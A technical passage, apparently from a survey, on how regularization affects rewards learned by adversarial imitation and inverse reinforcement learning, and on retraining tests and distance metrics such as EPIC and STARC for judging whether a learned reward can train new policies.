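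### Limiting the slope

The discriminator's network computes a logit ℓ and converts it to a probability D = 1/(1 + e^(−ℓ)). If the policy's states lie 0.1 from the expert's states and the slope of ℓ is at most 1, the logits of the two sets differ by at most 0.1. A discriminator that outputs 0.5 on the policy's states can then output at most 1/(1 + e^(−0.1)) = 0.525 on the expert's. Without the limit on the slope, the logit can rise by 10 or 20 over the same distance, which brings D close to 1.

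The limit has less effect on states that are farther apart. At a distance of 5, the logits can differ by 5, which is enough for D to go from 0.5 to 0.993. Limiting the slope therefore makes it hard for the discriminator to separate a recorded state from its close neighbours, but it can still use a large, irrelevant difference between states. The limit's effect also depends on units. Recording positions in millimetres instead of metres multiplies every distance by 1,000, so the same limit allows 1,000 times the difference in logits.

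A gradient penalty enforces the limit softly. Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis (2020), in *Lipschitzness Is All You Need to Tame Off-Policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, write the discriminator's loss as

loss + λ E_ζ[ (‖∇D(s, a)‖ − k)² ]

The gradient is with respect to the state and action, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and k is the target slope, often 1. The distribution ζ determines where the penalty applies. In the original version, which comes from image generation, each point drawn from ζ lies at a random position on the line between an expert sample and a policy sample. The formula also penalizes slopes below k, but a one-sided version that penalizes only slopes above k did about as well.

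This formula limits the slope of D, which is looser than limiting the slope of the logit. With a slope of 1, D can go from 0.5 to 0.6 over a distance of 0.1. The penalty is also an average over sampled points, so the network can still be steep elsewhere. This matters when the reward is reused, because a new policy in an altered environment may visit states far from those points.

Spectral normalization limits the slope everywhere. It divides each weight matrix W by its largest singular value σ(W), which is the most that W can stretch any vector:

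W ← W / σ(W)

No layer can then increase the distance between two inputs, and neither can the whole network if its activation functions have slopes of at most 1. Without this limit, two layers with singular values of 3 and 2 could produce a slope of 6. *Noise-Guided Transport for Imitation Learning* (2025) uses the same rule to bound a reward that compares the outputs of two networks. The bound holds even in places that neither the expert nor the policy has visited, but the reward there can still be wrong, because the bound only limits how quickly it changes.

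### Limiting the weights, the information or the size

Weight decay shrinks every weight a little at each update:

w ← (1 − ηλ)w − η∇L

where η is the learning rate and L is the loss. Smaller weights usually mean a smaller slope everywhere, but there is no fixed ceiling, because a strong enough gradient can keep a weight large.

Dropout sets a random selection of inputs or hidden units to zero in each training step and scales up the rest. This makes fragile cues unreliable but doesn't bound the slope of the learned reward. If each input has a 50% chance of being dropped, a cue that needs five exact numbers is available in only one of 32 steps on average, while a cue in a single number, such as speed, is available in half of them.

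An information bottleneck limits how much the discriminator can learn about each state. In *Variational Discriminator Bottleneck* (Peng, Kanazawa and colleagues, 2018), an encoder E(z | x) turns the input x into a noisy code z, and the discriminator receives only z. The constraint is

E[ KL( E(z | x) ‖ r(z) ) ] ≤ I_c

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the code for x is from a fixed reference distribution r(z). If every input had the same code, the divergence could be zero and the discriminator would learn nothing from z. The average divergence over an equal mix of expert and policy states is an upper bound on the information that z carries about x. During training, Peng and colleagues raise the weight of the penalty when this average is above I_c and lower it when it is below.

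They set I_c to 0.5 for imitating motion. Telling two equally common classes apart without error takes one bit. If the limit is in natural-log units, 0.5 is about 0.72 bits, so a discriminator that receives the noisy code must be wrong at least about 5% of the time. But the policy's reward comes from the discriminator's output at the mean of the code, without the noise, so this error rate does not directly bound the reward.

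Other methods, such as the clipping that Fanconi and colleagues used, limit the size of the reward instead. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, use a quadratic penalty,

(α/2) · ( ω E_E[r²] + (1 − ω) E_π[r²] )

where E_E and E_π are averages over the expert's and the policy's behaviour, and ω sets the balance between them. They point out that such a penalty need not make the reward smooth. A reward between −1 and 1 can still jump from one limit to the other between neighbouring states.

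Zhou and colleagues combine this penalty with one that keeps the policy near a reference policy. With N demonstrations and K episodes of training, they prove that the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/K + 1/N. Earlier error bounds in comparably general settings shrank more slowly, with the square roots of K and N. But this error is the distance from the solution of the regularized game, and the penalties move that solution. In the earlier two-number game with the expert at 1, both penalties together would leave the policy at 0.5 and the reward at 0.5x.

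### Is smoothness necessary?

Blondé and colleagues studied off-policy GAIL, which reuses data collected by earlier policies. In 12-hour runs on three simulated control tasks, agents without a gradient penalty learned almost nothing. Spectral normalization helped slightly on two of the tasks. Adding label smoothing, which replaces the expert's label of 1 with slightly noisy values, helped more, but the agents still performed far worse than the expert. In 48-hour runs, agents with the gradient penalty came close to expert performance. Blondé and colleagues concluded that a locally smooth reward is both necessary and sufficient for good performance in their computational setting.

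Their explanation concerns the value network, which learns partly from its own predictions. A sharp peak in the reward creates a peak in the predicted values, and the policy then overfits to that peak. A simplified version with a state-only reward and no randomness shows how steep the values can become. Let the reward's slope be at most δ, and let each step under the current policy stretch the distance between two states by a factor of at most C. The slope of the value function is then at most

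δ(1 + γC + γ²C² + …) = δ / (1 − γC)

if γC is below 1. With γ = 0.99 and C = 1, that is 100δ. If C is above about 1.01, there is no bound at all.

The on-policy experiments fit this explanation. On-policy GAIL relies less on such predictions, and its agents learned all five tasks without the penalty. They peaked earlier without it on Ant and Half-Cheetah, but earlier with it on Hopper, Walker2d and Humanoid.

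Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, tested the same question on a much larger scale. They trained more than 500,000 agents on ten combinations of task and demonstrations, varying more than 50 design choices, including seven kinds of discriminator regularization. Each dataset had 11 demonstrations, and they kept only every 20th step of each one. They compared options by the 95th percentile of the scores with each, which is roughly the best score to expect from 13 random configurations.

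Spectral normalization did best overall. The gradient penalty, dropout and weight decay were about equal and only slightly worse. On the four easiest tasks (Half-Cheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Ant), tuned agents did very well without any regularizer, and adding one made little or no difference. Regularization helped more on Humanoid, on tasks with a simulated five-fingered hand, and with human demonstrations. The two ordinary methods, weight decay and dropout, worked best at strong settings. The best weight decay coefficient was 10, much larger than is usual in supervised learning, and the best dropout rates were 50% for inputs and 75% for hidden units.

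Orsini and colleagues attribute the disagreement to Blondé and colleagues' use of a single configuration. Without a regularizer, the best learning rate for the discriminator was 0.000001, which is 100 to 300 times lower than the best rate for the policy's algorithm. Discriminators with a gradient penalty, spectral normalization, dropout or weight decay worked over a wider range of rates. An experiment with one fixed, higher rate could therefore make a regularizer look indispensable. Spectral normalization was inadequate in one paper and the best option in the other, so the surrounding settings clearly matter. The larger study is better evidence that a gradient penalty isn't strictly necessary, but it does not show that discriminators can do without any restraint, because a very low learning rate is also a restraint.

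### Better imitation, worse transfer

Both studies used the environment's true reward to score the policy trained alongside the discriminator, and neither froze the discriminator and trained a new policy on it. Chirra and colleagues, whose reward formula beat GAIL's in three of five regularization settings, evaluated their method the same way.

Ranking methods by how well they imitate can penalize features that make a reward reusable. Orsini and colleagues found that AIRL's policy term, log π, significantly lowered scores, mainly because it worked badly with soft actor-critic. They note that AIRL's modifications were meant to recover transferable rewards, which their experiments did not measure. They also chose settings using the true return, which is unavailable to someone with only demonstrations.

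Peng and colleagues found that when a simulated humanoid imitated single recorded motions, adding the bottleneck to GAIL reduced the average joint error from 0.74 to 0.36 radians for a backflip and from 1.31 to 0.40 for a dance. To test transfer, they learned rewards in two mazes, the C-maze from Fu and colleagues and an S-maze with two internal walls, then trained new policies on those rewards in mirror images of the mazes. The table gives the average true return and standard deviation over five runs.

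| Learned reward | Mirrored S-maze | Mirrored C-maze |
|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 1.0 ± 1.3 | −24.6 ± 7.2 |
| GAIL with bottleneck | 20.8 ± 39.7 | −65.6 ± 18.9 |
| AIRL | −0.2 ± 0.1 | −15.3 ± 7.8 |
| AIRL with gradient penalty | −0.1 ± 0.3 | −9.1 ± 0.4 |
| AIRL with noisy code, no limit | 62.3 ± 33.2 | −25.5 ± 7.2 |
| AIRL with bottleneck | 74.0 ± 38.7 | −10.0 ± 2.2 |
| AIRL with both | 156.5 ± 5.6 | −9.2 ± 0.4 |
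| Expert | 153.2 | −5.1 |

Better imitation is not evidence of a better reward. The bottleneck greatly improved GAIL's imitation but made its reward much worse for retraining in the C-maze. In the S-maze, the average return after retraining rose, but its standard deviation was nearly twice the average.

For AIRL, regularization did improve the reward. In the C-maze, the gradient penalty raised the average score and nearly eliminated the variation between runs. In the S-maze, AIRL was too unstable to learn a meaningful reward even with the penalty, but it matched the expert when the bottleneck was added. The information limit's contribution is less clear. In the S-maze, the noisy code scored 62.3 without the limit and 74.0 with it, a small difference given the variation between runs.

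AIRL with the bottleneck also used a state-only reward, a restriction that already removes much of the ambiguity in the reward. GAIL has no such restriction, which may explain why the same bottleneck helped AIRL but not GAIL, although the experiment does not isolate the cause.

### Why a smooth reward can still be a shaped one

If a regularizer favoured the true reward over its shaped versions, it could settle what the demonstrations leave open. But the true reward is often the steeper one. Consider a corridor of squares with the goal at the right-hand end. The true reward is 1 on the goal, where the episode ends, and 0 elsewhere, so it jumps by 1 between neighbouring squares. Let γ = 0.9, and use the potential Φ = 0.9^d, where d is the distance to the goal. The shaped reward is then

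goal: 1 − 1 = 0

stepping right: 0.9 × 0.9^(d−1) − 0.9^d = 0

stepping left: 0.9 × 0.9^(d+1) − 0.9^d = −0.19 × 0.9^d

The shaped reward's lowest value is −0.171, for stepping left from the square beside the goal. It never varies by more than 0.171, compared with 1 for the true reward, and both explain the expert's behaviour equally well. A penalty on steepness therefore favours the shaped reward. If the two actions are swapped, the shaped reward still penalizes "left", which now leads to the goal, while the true reward still works.

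The data cannot correct this preference. Villin and colleagues prove, for rewards that are linear in known features, that the same changes to the reward stay undetectable however far a penalty has already moved it.

Smoothness can still help with ambiguity. The chessboard pattern from earlier jumps by 1.9 between neighbouring squares, so a network that takes position as input would tend to avoid it if trained with a slope penalty. But the penalty favours the flattest reward that fits, which may or may not be closer to the true one. If a state-only restriction has already made the reward unique up to a constant, limiting its slope can only distort it. For example, with squares 0.1 apart and a maximum slope of 1, the goal's reward could exceed its neighbour's by only 0.1.

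In AIRL, the penalty's effect also depends on which function it applies to. Steep parts of the reward term g and the shaping term h can cancel in f, so a smooth f does not guarantee a smooth g.

A learned reward would be more useful if its gradient were correct. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) uses the gradient of the reward to infer hidden safety constraints from demonstrations. It compared a network trained only to predict the reward's values with one that was also penalized for deviating from the true gradient. Matching the gradient reduced constraint violations in all five environments, from 133.5 to 51.1 in one with a simulated runner and an obstacle. But this penalty requires the true reward, which inverse reinforcement learning is meant to find.

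### When to stop training

Early stopping limits how far the network can move from its starting point. If gradients are no larger than G, then after N steps of gradient descent with learning rate η the weights satisfy

‖θ_N − θ_0‖ ≤ NηG

A learning rate 100 times lower gives the same bound as stopping after a hundredth of the steps, which may be why very low rates worked in Orsini and colleagues' experiments.

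Without the true reward, an engineer can still check the discriminator on demonstrations kept out of training. Tucker, Gleave and Russell (2018), in *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games*, did this for AIRL on a simple catching game and the racing game Enduro, with eight demonstrations for each. They recorded how often the discriminator mistook new expert behaviour for the policy's. A rate above 50% is worse than guessing and indicates overfitting. (The discriminator should do better than 50% while the policy is still poor, so a rate below 50% is not by itself a sign that training is complete.)

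Training the discriminator on more of the policy's frames greatly reduced this error in both games. On Enduro, compressing the images reduced it even more. With compressed images and 1,024 frames, the error was lower than with raw images and about 16 times as many frames. But the number of frames affected the policy's score more than compression did, so the version with the lowest held-out error did not necessarily produce the highest score.

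Diwan and colleagues used another check that needs no true reward. They paused the policy's training but kept training the discriminator, and its rewards still had high variance. If a saved reward depends that much on a few more updates, choosing the stopping point carefully may not help.

Stopping training earlier also does not change what the network has learned to treat as similar. Early stopping on held-out demonstrations would have ended the earlier lookup table's training at R = 2.4, but the table would still have given unrecorded expert trajectories the same reward as bad ones. None of these checks tests whether the saved reward can train a new policy. Tucker and colleagues also scored only policies trained alongside the reward.

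### Penalizing disagreement between experts

A more specific penalty uses differences between experts. Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024), in *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*, assume that the demonstrations come in groups, for instance from people with different habits, and that all groups share the same goal. Whatever varies between groups is then probably irrelevant to the goal. They multiply the reward by a number w and add a penalty for each group e:

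λ (dL_e / dw)², evaluated at w = 1

where L_e is the loss on that group's demonstrations. If making the whole reward stronger or weaker would fit one group better, the derivative for that group is not zero. In exact maximum-entropy learning, the derivative is, apart from its sign, the average learned reward of the group's demonstrations minus the average under the model's own behaviour.

Suppose 90 demonstrations from one group pass a wall on the left, and 10 from another group pass it on the right. Ordinary fitting on the pooled data gives the left route an extra reward of log 9 = 2.2, so the model goes left 90% of the time and its average reward is 1.98. The average reward is 2.2 for the left group's demonstrations and 0 for the right group's. The penalties are λ times the squared differences from 1.98, or 0.05λ and 3.9λ. Both vanish if the two routes have the same reward. The method therefore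 treats the preference for the left as a habit and removes it, which is a mistake if the left route really is better. A reward of zero everywhere also has no penalty, so λ must not be too large.

In small grids, Ovinnikov and colleagues found that ordinary maximum-entropy learning overfitted to the recorded routes, and penalizing large weights did not prevent this. In one grid, the new penalty recovered the gradual rise towards the goal that all the experts had in common, while spectral normalization gave a simpler reward that lacked it.

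They also ran a transfer test on five simulated robots. For each robot, they learned a reward with AIRL from ten demonstrations, which they varied by adding noise to some of the expert's actions. They then froze the reward and trained a new policy for a million steps on a robot with altered physics. The table gives the average true return over five runs when they altered the body mass.

| Regularizer | Ant | Walker2d | Hopper | Half-Cheetah | Humanoid |
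|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 581 | −3 | 78 | 2,046 | 4,452 |
| Gradient penalty | 1,194 | 3,388 | 3,383 | 4,389 | 1,789 |
| Causal invariance | 1,880 | 4,163 | 3,335 | 4,478 | 5,108 |
| Expert | 3,168 | 3,565 | 3,120 | 4,341 | 4,774 |

They repeated the test with altered joint ranges, motor ranges and friction. Under each of the four changes, the gradient penalty helped on Walker2d, Hopper and Half-Cheetah but lowered the average on Humanoid. Causal invariance averaged higher than no regularizer in all 20 combinations of robot and change, and higher than the gradient penalty in 18. The averages for Ant are uncertain because its results varied so much between runs.

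While the reward and the policy were training together, however, the causal-invariance penalty had no significant effect on the policy's score, so an imitation benchmark would not have detected its benefit to the reward. Together with Peng and colleagues' result for GAIL, this shows that a regularizer can improve either the policy or the reward without improving the other.

The size of the improvement is less certain. Ovinnikov and colleagues chose the penalty strengths separately for each environment, trying two strengths for the gradient penalty but up to 12 combinations for causal invariance. When results are noisy, picking the best one favours the method with more attempts. They also trained the source policies with soft actor-critic, which produced poor AIRL rewards in Zhang, Zhou and Zhou's experiments. The baseline's collapse on Walker2d may therefore come from the training loop rather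 than overfitting. The tabulated scores are all for altered robots, so they do not show whether the unregularized rewards could have trained a new policy on the original ones.

The altered physics was also a mild change. An action that moved a leg forward still did so on a heavier robot, unlike in the corridor, where the actions were swapped. The results are therefore better evidence that the rewards were not memorized or unstable than that they were free of shaping.

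### Eight properties of a text

Recent theory and benchmarks have mostly continued to measure imitation. Hwang and colleagues' 2025 penalty on irrelevant inputs is an exception, since they used the finished reward to choose trajectories. Another exception, PARED, restricts what the reward can depend on, as engineers did before reward networks. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) uses it to train language models from example answers. Instead of the text, the discriminator receives eight numbers: scores for helpfulness and harmlessness from another language model, five topic proportions, and the length. It computes a weighted sum of 44 terms (the numbers, their squares and their pairwise products), with weights that anyone can inspect. The reward is log D, where D is the discriminator's output.

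Such a small model cannot memorize answers word for word, but it can still learn a shortcut. Wiliński and colleagues fitted one discriminator for adult readers and one for children, using 4,000 demonstrations in total, then froze both and used them as the reward to train a fine-tuned 3-billion-parameter model. The average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although the demonstrations averaged 532. This happened because the learned weights favor length. In the adult discriminator, that increase multiplies the odds that an answer is classified as an expert's by about ten, ignoring products of length with other features. The reward, log D, can never exceed 0, but this upper bound did not prevent the problem.

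The failure was detectable from held-out demonstrations, without access to a true reward. The probability that the discriminator scored a random held-out demonstration above a random answer from the policy fell to 7.6%, meaning that it usually rated the policy's answers as more expert than the expert's own. When Wiliński and colleagues instead refitted the discriminator as the policy changed, this probability stayed near 54% and the average answer length stayed near 648 tokens.

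They also tried leaving length out. The table shows how often another language model preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's, excluding ties.

| Starting model | Features | Frozen reward | Refitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Seven, without length | 83.2% | 84.6% |
| Fine-tuned | Seven, without length | 83.7% | 84.6% |
| Original | Eight | 67.0% | 72.1% |
| Fine-tuned | Eight | 58.1% | 85.8% |

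With the length feature removed, the frozen reward was almost as good as the refitted one. Removing that one feature repaired the reward itself, while refitting kept the policy working with a reward that would have failed if frozen. A person still had to judge which feature to remove, although inspectable weights make that easier.

The features alone also account for much of the improvement. When Wiliński and colleagues trained the original model on the plain average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores, a reward that used no demonstrations, it won 72.4% of comparisons, about the same as with PARED's eight features. Starting from the fine-tuned model, the learned weights did better than the plain average, winning 85.8% against 73.8%. On a second model, Gemma 3 4B, the plain average did better, winning 75.9% against 61.8%. The demonstrations came from a language model, and a single language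 model judged the answers, so some of the gains may reflect that judge's stylistic bias.

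## Whether a finished reward can train a new policy

In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues trained AIRL in the maze that Fu and colleagues had used. With a state-only reward, the policy trained alongside it scored −5.43, close to the −5.19 of a policy trained on the true reward. But when they froze the learned reward and trained new policies on it in the same maze, those policies averaged −27.3 over nine runs. The state-action version also failed, with new policies scoring −30.7 compared with −5.05 for the policy trained alongside it.

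The first policy learned from a long series of rewards, and the final reward only had to keep that policy from getting worse. Suppose that a discriminator starts by rewarding the policy for getting round the wall. Once the policy always does so, as the expert does, getting round the wall no longer distinguishes it from the expert, and later updates may remove the reward for it. The policy keeps the skill because nothing pushes it to change. But a new policy starts by moving at random, and the final reward doesn't help it learn to get round the wall. Gleave and colleagues similarly suggest that the rewards are reasonable in the states the first policy visits but not in those an untrained policy visits.

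### The retraining test

One can test a learned reward by freezing it, training a newly initialized policy on it, and scoring that policy by the true reward. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Duan and colleagues (2023) call the policy trained alongside the reward the sampler and the new one the relearner. They argue that if a method's rewards fail this test, the method has at most learned a policy, using the reward as a training aid. That may be enough for someone who needs only the policy, but not for someone who later wants to use a better algorithm or a different kind of agent.

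A good reward can fail the test if the reinforcement learning algorithm doesn't optimize it properly. Training another policy on the true reward, with the same algorithm and number of steps, helps to rule this out. In the maze, that policy did well, so the algorithm was adequate. The control isn't perfect, because two rewards with the same best policy can differ in how easy they are to learn from, as Szot and colleagues' handwritten rewards did.

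A bad reward can also train a policy that scores well. In an example from Gleave and colleagues, a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks A first, C second and B last. The new policy goes to A, so it gets a perfect score. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the state the user likes least.

### Rewards learned from preferences

McKinney and colleagues studied retraining in more detail than most, but their rewards were learned from preferences, not demonstrations. In each round, the sampler produces short pieces of behaviour, a labeller picks the better of two, and the reward network learns to predict these choices. If one piece has a total reward 1 higher than the other, the model predicts that the labeller will prefer it 73% of the time. The labels were generated from the true reward, so they contained no human error.

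Their continuous-control task was Half-Cheetah, with 2,000 comparisons of 50-step trajectory segments. They varied only how long the sampler trained between rounds, for a total of 1 million to 8 million steps. For each setting, they learned ten rewards and trained five new policies on each. When the samplers trained longer, they performed better, but the new policies performed worse.

The mix of data probably explains this. With 8 million steps, nearly all the comparisons were between pieces of good behaviour, while with 1 million they covered the range from bad to good. McKinney and colleagues suggest that the reward from the longer run overfits to good behaviour and so guides an untrained policy poorly. An engineer who judged the reward by the sampler's performance would have picked the worst setting.

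The second task was a grid of 20 by 20 cells, divided into two rooms by a wall with a narrow gap. The true reward ranges from −1 to 10 per cell and favors staying in the inside room. McKinney and colleagues computed the relearners' noisy-optimal policies for the learned reward exactly instead of training them, so poor results can't be due to the reinforcement learning algorithm. Across 20 runs with a single reward network, some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. With an average of five networks instead, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler, and the samplers' own scores hardly changed.

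The samplers had mostly stayed inside, so the data contained little information about the outside room, and single networks gave some cells there very high rewards by chance. Averaging several networks makes these errors smaller. If the errors in 200 outside cells were independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the largest would be about 2.7 on average for one network and 1.2 for the mean of five. The relearner goes wherever the learned reward is highest, so the largest error matters much more than the typical one.

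These experiments are indirect evidence about inverse reinforcement learning. The training loops are similar, because in both the policy determines which behaviour the reward network learns from, but preference comparisons contain information about bad behaviour that demonstrations lack. Rewards learned from preferences don't always fail. In Gleave and colleagues' maze, new policies trained on such a reward averaged −5.57.

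### Keeping the reward when the policy catches up

*f-IRL* aims to produce a single stationary reward, meaning one that would lead a new policy to the expert's behaviour if it trained on nothing else. The method compares how often the expert and the noisy-optimal agent visit each state, with frequencies ρ_E(s) and ρ_θ(s), and reduces a chosen measure of the difference. The gradient of that measure with respect to the reward's weights is

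∇L(θ) = (1/αn) · cov( Σ_t h(ρ_E(s_t)/ρ_θ(s_t)), Σ_t ∇r_θ(s_t) )

Here α is the temperature, n is the number of steps, and the covariance is over the agent's own trajectories. The function h depends on the chosen measure and is always decreasing. For the forward KL divergence, h(u) = −u.

In the earlier maze example, the expert always passed the wall on the left and the agent did so 60% of the time. Treat the choice as a single step, with α = 1. The ratio is 1/0.6 = 1.67 on the left and 0 on the right, so h is −1.67 and 0. The gradient for the left gap's reward is the covariance between h and an indicator for going left:

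0.6 × (−1.67) − (−1.00 × 0.6) = −0.4

Gradient descent therefore raises the left gap's reward, at the same rate of 0.4 as the maximum-entropy gradient did.

When the agent matches the expert, the ratio is 1 everywhere. The sum of h is then the same for every trajectory, so its covariance with anything is zero and the reward stops changing. GAIL uses a function of this ratio as the reward, so its reward becomes constant at that point. *f-IRL* uses the ratio only to update the reward, so the reward keeps the effects of earlier updates. When only recordings are available, a discriminator estimates the ratio in each round.

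The method still alternates between updating the reward and the policy, and in practice each round only partly optimizes the policy for the current reward, so the formula doesn't guarantee a usable reward. The retraining test gives better evidence of whether the reward is usable. The table shows true returns as a fraction of the expert's, with one demonstration per task. The *f-IRL* rows average three versions of the method, and the maximum-entropy baseline also uses a neural network reward.

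| | Hopper | Walker2d | Half-Cheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *f-IRL*, policy trained alongside | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| *f-IRL*, new policy | 0.93 | 0.88 | 1.02 | 0.82 |
| Maximum entropy, policy trained alongside | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Maximum entropy, new policy | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.79 |

Alternating training can therefore produce a useful reward. The new gradient can't be the main reason, since the baseline did about as well. AIRL's reward failed on Half-Cheetah (−0.03), the only task where *f-IRL* tested it. But that version of AIRL used soft actor-critic, and Zhang, Zhou and Zhou had also obtained poor AIRL rewards with soft actor-critic.

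The downstream experiment used a point in a square room with a hard-to-reach goal and distracting rewards on the way. *f-IRL* first learned a reward for visiting the whole room evenly, then added it to the task's reward as a shaping potential:

r = r_task + λ( γ r_prior(s') − r_prior(s) )

Soft actor-critic did poorly without the added shaping term. It reached good scores over a wider range of settings when that term came from *f-IRL*'s reward than when it came from GAIL's discriminator. Shaping can't change the optimal policy, so this experiment tests whether a learned reward helps exploration, not whether it describes the right goal.

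On the disabled ant, new policies scored 141.1 with *f-IRL*'s reward and 145.5 with the maximum-entropy one, less than half of the 315.5 with the true reward. The table in *f-IRL* also lists 130.3 for AIRL, but that figure and the 315.5 match Fu and colleagues' results exactly and probably come from their paper. The gap of about 11 points between *f-IRL* and AIRL is between separate experiments, so it is weak evidence of which method transfers better. The table also gives −29.9 for GAIL's policy on the ant, which is Fu and colleagues' score for the maze.

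### A small average error and a large loss

Suppose an agent chooses one place to go, and the episode ends there. Suppose also that the learned reward is correct everywhere except in a ditch that almost never appears in the training data.

| | Target | Other squares | Ditch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the training data | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| True reward | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Learned reward | 1 | 0 | 5 |

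The average error on the training data is 0.001 × 5 = 0.005, or half a percent of the true reward's range. A new policy trained on this reward goes to the ditch and gets 0 instead of 1. A policy that already goes to the target and explores little might never find the ditch and so get a perfect score.

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, call this an error-regret mismatch. Regret is the true value that a policy gives up, on a scale from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst. They prove that if the training data give every state and action some probability, a low enough average error guarantees low regret. In a summary of the paper, Lukas Fluri gives the condition for keeping the regret below L as

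ε < (1 − γ)/√2 · (range of J / range of R) · min D(s, a) · L

where ε is the average error as a fraction of the reward's range, J is a policy's expected total reward, and D(s, a) is the share of the data with that state and action. In the example, the ditch attracts the agent only if the reward there is too high by at least 1, which alone adds 0.001 to the average error. Any reward with a smaller average error is therefore safe. The formula gives 0.0007, which is stricter by a factor of √2.

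The guarantee is hard to use because it depends on how often the rarest state-action pair appears in the data. With 1,000 states and four actions, that pair can make up at most 1/4,000 of the data. To guarantee a regret below 0.1, the average error must then be less than 0.002% of the reward's range, even if the data cover all pairs equally.

For any fixed average error, some data distributions permit high regret. This can happen when a bad policy's states and actions make up less than a fraction ε of the data, because the reward can be badly wrong there and still have an average error below ε. If at least 1/ε bad policies visit entirely different states and actions from one another, every distribution permits high regret, because the data can't cover them all well enough. Fluri's example is a chatbot that could give the same harmful answer in a huge number of unusual styles. Penalizing the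 policy for moving away from a reference policy doesn't prevent high regret if the data cover the worst policy thinly enough.

These are worst-case results, and Fluri notes that deep learning often does better than the worst case. They are also stated in terms of an error that inverse reinforcement learning can't measure, because demonstrations don't include reward values. This error counts harmless shaping as a mistake, so a reward can fail the condition and still train a good policy.

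### Comparing rewards without training a policy

If the true reward is known, as it is in a benchmark, one can compare the learned reward with it directly. Subtracting one from the other doesn't work, because two rewards can differ greatly and still produce the same behaviour. Gleave and colleagues' method, EPIC, first removes shaping by converting each reward R to a standard form:

C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[ γR(s', A, S') − R(s, A, S') − γR(S, A, S') ]

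S, S' and A are states and an action drawn independently at random. To check that shaping disappears, let m be the average potential. The four terms then contribute

(γΦ(s') − Φ(s)) + (γ²m − γΦ(s')) + (Φ(s) − γm) + (γm − γ²m) = 0

The second step computes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a chosen set of transitions and converts it to a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2). The distance is 0 for rewards that differ only by shaping and positive scaling, 0.71 for uncorrelated rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

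Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance limits the regret of the best policy for the learned reward, even under new dynamics, provided the transitions chosen for computing the distance cover those the optimal policies produce. The bound is 16K‖R‖₂/(1 − γ) times the distance, where ‖R‖₂ is the size of the true reward and K grows as coverage gets worse. With 16 states, four actions and even coverage, K can be as large as 1,024. At γ = 0.9 the multiplier is then about 164,000 times ‖R‖₂, so the bound is far too loose to predict a score.

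In the maze experiments, however, the EPIC distance itself was a good predictor of new policies' true returns. The table gives EPIC distances for transitions from a random policy, an expert and a mixture of the two, followed by the true returns.

| Reward | Random | Expert | Mixture | New policy, same maze | New policy, altered maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from reward values | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
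| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, state-only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state-action | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Gleave and colleagues designed the Mirage reward to make the method fail. It equals the true reward except near one remote spot, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal. Random and expert behaviour hardly ever reach that spot, so the distance computed from either is tiny, but a new policy that optimizes Mirage finds it. Only the mixture, which gets past the wall and then wanders, reveals the error. Like an average error, a distance can miss flaws in a reward if the transitions don't include the places where the reward is wrong.

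EPIC also compares rewards on transitions that can't happen, because it draws S and S' independently. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that this evaluates a learned reward outside its training data, where its values are inaccurate. It proposes DARD, which samples next states from the actual dynamics instead.

STARC, a family of distances from Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, also uses the dynamics. One version replaces the reward of each action by

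E[ R(s, a, s') + γV(s') − V(s) ]

where V is the value of a fixed policy, such as a random one, under R. It then rescales the result and measures the distance. The average over next states removes shaping, along with any difference in how a reward divides the same average among possible outcomes. A STARC distance is 0 exactly when two rewards rank all policies alike, and it bounds the worst-case regret from above and below. Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for this version of STARC.

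STARC distances depend on the environment's dynamics, so one must choose the right dynamics to compute them. In the swapped-actions example, log π and the true reward rank all policies in the same order before the swap, so their STARC distance is 0. After the swap, they rank the policies in opposite orders, and the distance is at its maximum. A distance computed in the source environment would therefore miss the problem. EPIC doesn't depend on the dynamics, and its distance is above 0 in both cases.

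Some changes to a reward affect training but not these distances. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) lists scaling, constant shifts and shaping as the changes that don't affect EPIC. But a noisy agent behaves more randomly if rewards are small, a constant bonus can change behaviour if episodes can end early, and shaping can determine whether an algorithm learns anything in the time available. The distances therefore predict regret best when an algorithm can find a nearly optimal policy. Estimates of the distances can also be poor in continuous tasks. On a simulated arm, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between the true reward and a shaped copy of it, although the correct value is 0. The estimates still ranked the rewards correctly, with 1.26 for a reward that added a second target and 1.71 for the negated reward.

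### Four tests under one name

Papers use "transfer" and "generalization" for tests that make different demands on a reward.

| What is new | What the reward has to get right |
|---|---|
| Only the policy | States on the way from random behaviour to expert behaviour |
| Starting points | States that the expert rarely or never visited |
| Goals | How the reward changes when the goal does |
| Dynamics | What is valuable in itself, apart from what actions used to lead to |

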